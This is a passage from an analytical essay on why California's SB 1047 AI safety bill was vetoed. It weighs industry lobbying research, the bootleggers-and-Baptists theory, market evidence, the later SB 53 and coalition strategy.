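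Others thought the industry had won before the bill reached Newsom. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), in *California SB 1047*, complained that lobbyists had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". They run the Transparency Coalition, which wants AI companies to disclose their training data. They compared the amended bill to a law that holds an oil company accountable for careless drilling only after a spill. The comparison was roughly true of the bill's fines, but the attorney general could still have asked a court to stop a careless developer before any harm occurred.

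The best-known evidence that American politics favours organised business is Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 proposed national policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each took place within four years. They estimated how much the outcome depended on the opinions of middle-income people, the opinions of affluent people and the positions of interest groups.

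When support among the affluent rose from 20 to 80 per cent, the chance of a policy change rose from 18 to 45 per cent. When interest groups moved from strong opposition to strong support, the chance rose from 16 to 47 per cent. Middle-income opinion made almost no difference, and the chance stayed near 30 per cent. Even changes that 80 per cent of the public wanted happened only about 43 per cent of the time, so it is normal for a popular proposal to fail.

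Other political scientists doubt that the middle class has so little influence. Bashir (2015) pointed out that affluent and middle-income people usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose opinion mattered. When he simulated data in which middle-income people had about half as much influence as the affluent, Gilens and Page's method wrongly put that influence at roughly zero in more than a fifth of trials. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, found that policy ends up about where it would be if politicians followed the middle class and ignored the affluent. Wlezien, who re-examined the question with Branham and Soroka in *When do the Rich Win?*, told the CPS Blog that when the two groups disagree, "it's still a coin flip" whether a policy passes.

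These criticisms matter less for SB 1047 than they may seem to, because the fight was not between income groups. Even tech workers supported the bill in AIPI's polling. Gilens and Page's result about interest groups is more relevant, and the critics mostly don't challenge it.

Having more money doesn't usually decide which interest group wins. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues asked Washington lobbyists what they had most recently worked on, which gave them a nearly random sample of 98 issues. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52 per cent of the issues they could compare, and the side that gave more to campaigns did so on 47 per cent. Resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success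 and failure, according to the book's synopsis.

Spending attracts opposition, so the two sides often end up evenly matched. Rich and poor groups also work together and share their wins. A very large advantage did seem to help. Among groups that had one, defenders of existing policy won on six of seven issues, while challengers won on five of twelve.

Averages like these can miss the kind of influence that Newsom's critics describe. Corporations in the sample had, on average, more than twice as many allies at the top of government as citizens' groups. One lobbyist complained that a political ally had voted the right way but hadn't pressed colleagues to do the same, because he hoped to raise money from high-tech companies. Spending reports would not show this kind of influence. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) reconciles the two bodies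 of research by suggesting that a few entrenched groups tend to get their way while everybody else's spending cancels out.

The AI lobby has grown quickly since SB 1047. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counted federal lobbyists who reported working on AI, data centres or driverless vehicles. According to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), there were 1,672 in 2022 and 6,110 in 2025, and 91 of the 100 organisations that employed the most of these lobbyists were companies or business groups. Hillier's *Capitol Hill Climbing* (2026) reports that eight of the largest technology companies spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* describes research on AI companies that hire former policymakers and on public officials who own shares in companies the government regulates.

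This research shows that the industry tried to influence policymakers and had access to them. To show that the industry captured a decision, a researcher would also need evidence that its pressure changed the result and that the result was against the public interest. Nobody has produced that evidence for the veto.

Industry influence is a good explanation for the August amendments and for rich opponents' easy access to Newsom, but a poor one for the votes in the legislature. The same companies lobbied there and lost in both houses, and they didn't clearly outspend the bill's sponsors in Sacramento. If money decided the outcome, it probably did so through relationships with the governor that went back years. Scott Alexander, who believed this, wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the winners had "been optimizing for political clout for decades".

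### Who the organised minority was

The bill's opponents give almost the opposite explanation. The business group CalChamber argued in *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025) that start-ups, small businesses, researchers and academics would have lost the chance to build on the most capable models. It added that these groups often disagree, and that no other AI bill had drawn such a wide range of critics. Andreessen Horowitz also presented itself as a defender of small developers. On this view, the safety groups were the concentrated interest, a small number of people with intense beliefs and rich donors, and their law would have placed a small burden on each of millions of other people.

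Those losses could have been real and still have gone unnoticed. If the bill had kept some open models off the market, and this had cost ten million Californian users $5 each, they would have lost $50 million in total, but hardly any of them would have written to a legislator about it.

This account explains the bill's origins well. Many of the first supporters were organisations that existed to work on AI safety, and there is little sign that ordinary voters had asked for the bill. But a strong belief is different from a private stake. A catastrophe would hurt Jaan Tallinn, who heavily funded two of the sponsors, no more than it would hurt anyone else. He took the danger more seriously than most people and could afford to spend more on preventing it. The investors who opposed the bill, by contrast, stood to lose money that other people did not.

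The start-ups were also much better organised than diffuse losers usually are, because investors with shares in many of them had a reason to organise them. Most Californians who heard the argument about open-source AI still supported the bill, so users of AI didn't generally see themselves as the bill's victims. Two organised minorities each claimed to speak for a much larger group that mostly took no part in the fight.

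Trumbull argues in *Strength in Numbers* (2012) that diffuse interests win more often than Olson's argument suggests. His case studies cover consumer, retail, credit, drug and farm policy in several countries. He concludes that diffuse groups have less trouble organising than persuading legislators that their aims are more legitimate than the industry's. Successful groups form what he calls "legitimacy coalitions" of activists, companies and regulators, united by a story about the public interest, such as wider access to goods or protection from harm. Trumbull uses this to explain why industry had less power over European farm policy and American drug policy than people commonly think.

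In 2024, SB 1047's supporters promised protection from harm, and its opponents promised access to open models. The supporters included activists, but few large companies and no regulator. A year later, SB 53 had the backing of activists and Anthropic, as well as a report from the governor's own experts. Trumbull's coalition theory fits that change well, but such theories are easy to fit once the result is known.

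### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle observed that two different groups benefited from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists wanted people to drink less, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws. Bootleggers wanted the laws because they made more money by selling alcohol when legal shops were closed.

The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm later fought SB 1047, applied this theory to AI in a 2023 essay. He cast people who sincerely feared AI as the Baptists, and the heads of AI companies who asked for regulation as the bootleggers, who would profit if it protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. This was a reasonable suspicion at the time, when the leaders of several large developers were warning the public about their own products.

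But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten took this as proof that the theory was wrong about the bill, and it is strong evidence. A company gains from this kind of rule only if the rule hurts its competitors more than it hurts the company. SB 1047 put its duties on the largest developers and exempted most small ones, so it seems poorly suited to keeping small ones out.

The large developers' opposition to the bill doesn't quite show that they had nothing to gain from it. If the bill had brought a company $50 million in extra sales by discouraging open models, but exposed it to $200 million in legal risk, the company would still have opposed it. Start-ups could then have been right to fear the bill's effect on competition, even if they were mistaken in thinking that the large companies were behind it.

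The two large developers that were friendlier to the bill don't fit the role of bootlegger well either. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, called his endorsement a "tough call", according to Fortune (2024), and his young company had done less safety work than its main competitors. Anthropic already had a detailed safety policy, so strict technical requirements might have burdened its competitors more than Anthropic itself, but it asked legislators to remove many of them.

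Critics had also treated Dan Hendrycks as a kind of bootlegger because of his safety-testing start-up, until he gave up his shares in it. Alexander first valued the shares at about $20 million, but a later footnote in Astral Codex Ten corrects this. They were worth far less, and the $20 million was equity in xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down.

The theory fits later events better. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which made competitors do some of what Anthropic already did, and then gave $20 million to a network that supports such laws. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a subtler process, in which companies shape rules to suit their business without any corruption, often by exploiting existing regulations. A company can therefore sincerely oppose a law and still learn to profit from it after it passes.

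### Whether the bill lost on its merits

Many critics say that SB 1047 failed because it was a bad bill. CalChamber objected to "regulating a technology that does not yet exist" in response to threats that did not seem imminent. It also asked how a developer could take reasonable care to prevent its model from helping with biological weapons, when it could never completely rule out misuse. Courts already apply the reasonable care standard, which doesn't require the risk to be zero, to many products that sometimes kill people. But there were few precedents for AI, so a cautious company had reason to worry about how a jury would apply the standard.

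Dean Ball thought the bill tried to do too much at once. After the veto, he suggested splitting it into separate bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency, and expected serious work on any one of them to produce something sensible.

People more sympathetic to regulation also found fault with the drafting. Kohler and Klaus argued that SB 1047 became a "lightning rod" partly because its first version contained unnecessary perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language that could have affected open models. Legislators fixed much of this by August, but opponents had already spent months telling founders they could go to jail. A more careful first draft might have drawn less opposition.

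The bill's merits were hard for legislators to judge because many of the experts had a stake in the answer. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 paper, urged governments to base AI rules on better evidence, much as Newsom did in his veto message. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that five of the 2024 paper's seventeen authors had ties to companies that the paper didn't disclose. The five included a vice president at Meta and co-founders of World Labs and Databricks, two companies whose founders had spoken against SB 1047. Their arguments could still be right, but a legislator who read the paper couldn't allow for those ties.

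Alexander looked to the stock market for a more neutral measure of the bill's likely effect. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33 per cent chance of becoming law the day before the veto, so if investors expected it to devastate the industry, the veto should have raised share prices by about a third of the damage they expected from the law. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 per cent on average, the same as the Nasdaq index.

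The lack of a clear rise in share prices after the veto is good evidence against the most extreme predictions of the bill's harm, but weak evidence about anything smaller. If the bill would have cost a company $30 billion, and investors gave it a one-in-three chance of becoming law, the veto should have added about $10 billion to the company's value. For a company worth $3 trillion, that is a rise of 0.3 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movement. OpenAI, Anthropic and most of the start-ups were not publicly traded. Alexander replied that harm to start-ups should have shown up in the share price of Nvidia, which sells them chips, but Nvidia also sells vast numbers of chips to the largest companies.

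SB 53 is the best evidence that SB 1047's design mattered. It dropped most of the provisions that critics had disliked, and no large developer openly opposed it. But the same changes also made it much cheaper for the industry, so its easier passage can't show whether critics had objected to SB 1047's flaws or to its cost. CalChamber had called SB 1047 beyond repair and Newsom never asked for changes, so better drafting would probably not have been enough to save the bill in 2024.

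### The advantage of leaving the law alone

SB 1047 was an attempt to change the law, and most such attempts fail. Baumgartner and colleagues studied 98 issues and found that policy had not changed on 68 of them after two years, or on 58 after four. Hillier's *You (Probably) Don't Know How Pressure Politics Work* cites figures showing that 81 per cent of American advocates who defended existing policy reported at least some success, compared with 41 per cent of those who wanted change.

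The head of government made an even bigger difference. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that the chance of policy change within two years was 24 per cent in a typical case, but 6 per cent when the president's administration defended existing policy. Policy changed significantly in that time on only one of the 18 issues where it did so. A California governor's opposition is even harder to overcome, because legislators there have not overridden the veto of a bill since 1979.

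A friendly president can also help a weak group beat a rich one. Activists with little money supported a measure to allow cheap generic AIDS drugs for Africa, and large drug companies opposed it. Congress dropped the measure, but President Clinton then introduced it by executive order. SB 1047's supporters had no such ally in the governor.

Newsom's power to veto was necessary for the outcome, but it can't explain why he used it on this bill. He let about five in six bills that reached him that year become law, and he had the same power in 2025, when he signed SB 53. Something else, such as his own views, pressure from people he knew, or the contents of the bills, must explain why he vetoed one and signed the other.

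The advantage of defending the status quo, which helped the industry against SB 1047, worked against it in the 2025 fight over the moratorium on state AI laws. Technology companies had far more money and lobbyists in Washington than the safety groups, but this time the companies were asking for a change.

### Whether the defeat helped

Some supporters immediately argued that losing would make them stronger. Senator Scott Wiener's press release on the veto included a statement that the bill had "inspired a national movement for action on AI safety". Alexander thought the campaign had proved that safety advocates could stand up to large technology companies, put both sides' beliefs on record, and shown that most Californians agreed with the advocates. He wrote, "Next year we'll get the actual policy victory." Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

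Advocates usually lobby on an issue for years. On 62 of the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, advocates were active both before and after the researchers' first two-year period. Policy had changed on 30 of the 98 issues after two years and on 40 after four. A failed bill is therefore often an early stage of a longer campaign, but most stalled causes in the sample did not succeed in the next two years either.

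The campaign for SB 1047 gave the safety groups allies, a public reputation and a legislator with experience of the subject. They would have had all of these even if Newsom had signed the bill. The veto added his written promise to act, a group of experts whose report he would find hard to ignore, and a grievance that helped supporters raise money and attract attention.

However, the supporters lost the law. If they valued SB 1047 at 100 points and SB 53 at 40, the veto left them 60 points worse off. A federal law worth 300 points would make up for that only if the defeat raised its chance of passing by at least 20 percentage points. Signing SB 1047 might also have helped a federal law, because other states could have copied it, as investors had feared.

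Eleveld and Jaisimha probably made the best argument that a defeat could be useful. They worried that if Newsom signed the weakened bill, legislators would ignore AI in later years because they believed SB 1047 "took care of all that". SB 53 provides some evidence on this, since it was weaker than SB 1047 and California still passed two more AI safety laws within a year. A mild first law doesn't seem to have stopped legislators from acting, but it hasn't led them to anything as strong as SB 1047, as both later laws only prepare for voluntary audits.

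### Whether to join the other critics of AI

After the veto, Rob Wiblin, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, asked whether people worried about extinction should "join a popular front for an Omnibus AI Bill". The bill would combine SB 1047 with measures on jobs, actors' likenesses, disinformation and other present harms.

Ball urged the AI safety movement not to form an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation, which he feared would turn it into just another left-wing cause. He thought most people in the movement liked science and technology and distrusted heavy state intervention, which made them natural partners for optimists like him. He admitted that the alliance might work and could even be the easier path.

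Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that coalition members don't have to agree on everything, and that safety groups should compare what each side could offer. He doubted that Ball could offer much, since SB 1047's backers had already weakened the bill considerably and he saw no sign of opponents who would have accepted a slightly weaker version. He was also surprised by how friendly the socialist press had become. Lovely had argued in Jacobin that people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe faced the same opponents, trillion-dollar companies. Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, wrote that using AI had persuaded him that it was powerful and dangerous. Alexander thought the fight had helped win over the left, because many there had suspected safety advocates of working for the technology companies.

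Research on coalitions gives both sides some support. Baumgartner and colleagues found that having more organisations on a side barely improved its chances. Who the members were may have mattered more. Business won nine of the 11 issues on which it opposed unions, but only nine of the 16 on which it faced citizens' groups allied with unions or professional associations. These numbers are small, but they suggest that unions and citizens' groups may do better together than unions do alone. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners* describes a seven-year study of more than 1,700 social, racial and economic justice coalitions, which found that only certain kinds systematically help their members succeed.

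Whether combining demands in one bill helps a coalition depends largely on whether each partner will fight for the others' demands. Suppose a bill has five unrelated parts, and a governor has a 15 per cent chance of finding each one unacceptable. If any one of them is enough for a veto, the combined bill has only a 44 per cent chance of surviving. As separate bills, each part has an 85 per cent chance. Combining them makes sense only if the larger coalition puts enough pressure on the governor to make up the difference. A union whose members are worried about their jobs may not use much of its influence to protect a clause about biological weapons.

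California has mostly followed Ball's advice since then, though not necessarily because he gave it. It passed SB 53 on transparency and whistleblowers, then separate laws on audits in 2026. Each was less demanding than the part of SB 1047 it replaced. The broad alliance had its greatest success in Washington in 2025, when its members had to agree only on what they opposed. They have not yet shown that they can agree on a law, and the Democrats who won Congress in 2026 are divided in much the same way. A safety group that joined every faction would have to decide which of their demands were worth losing votes over.
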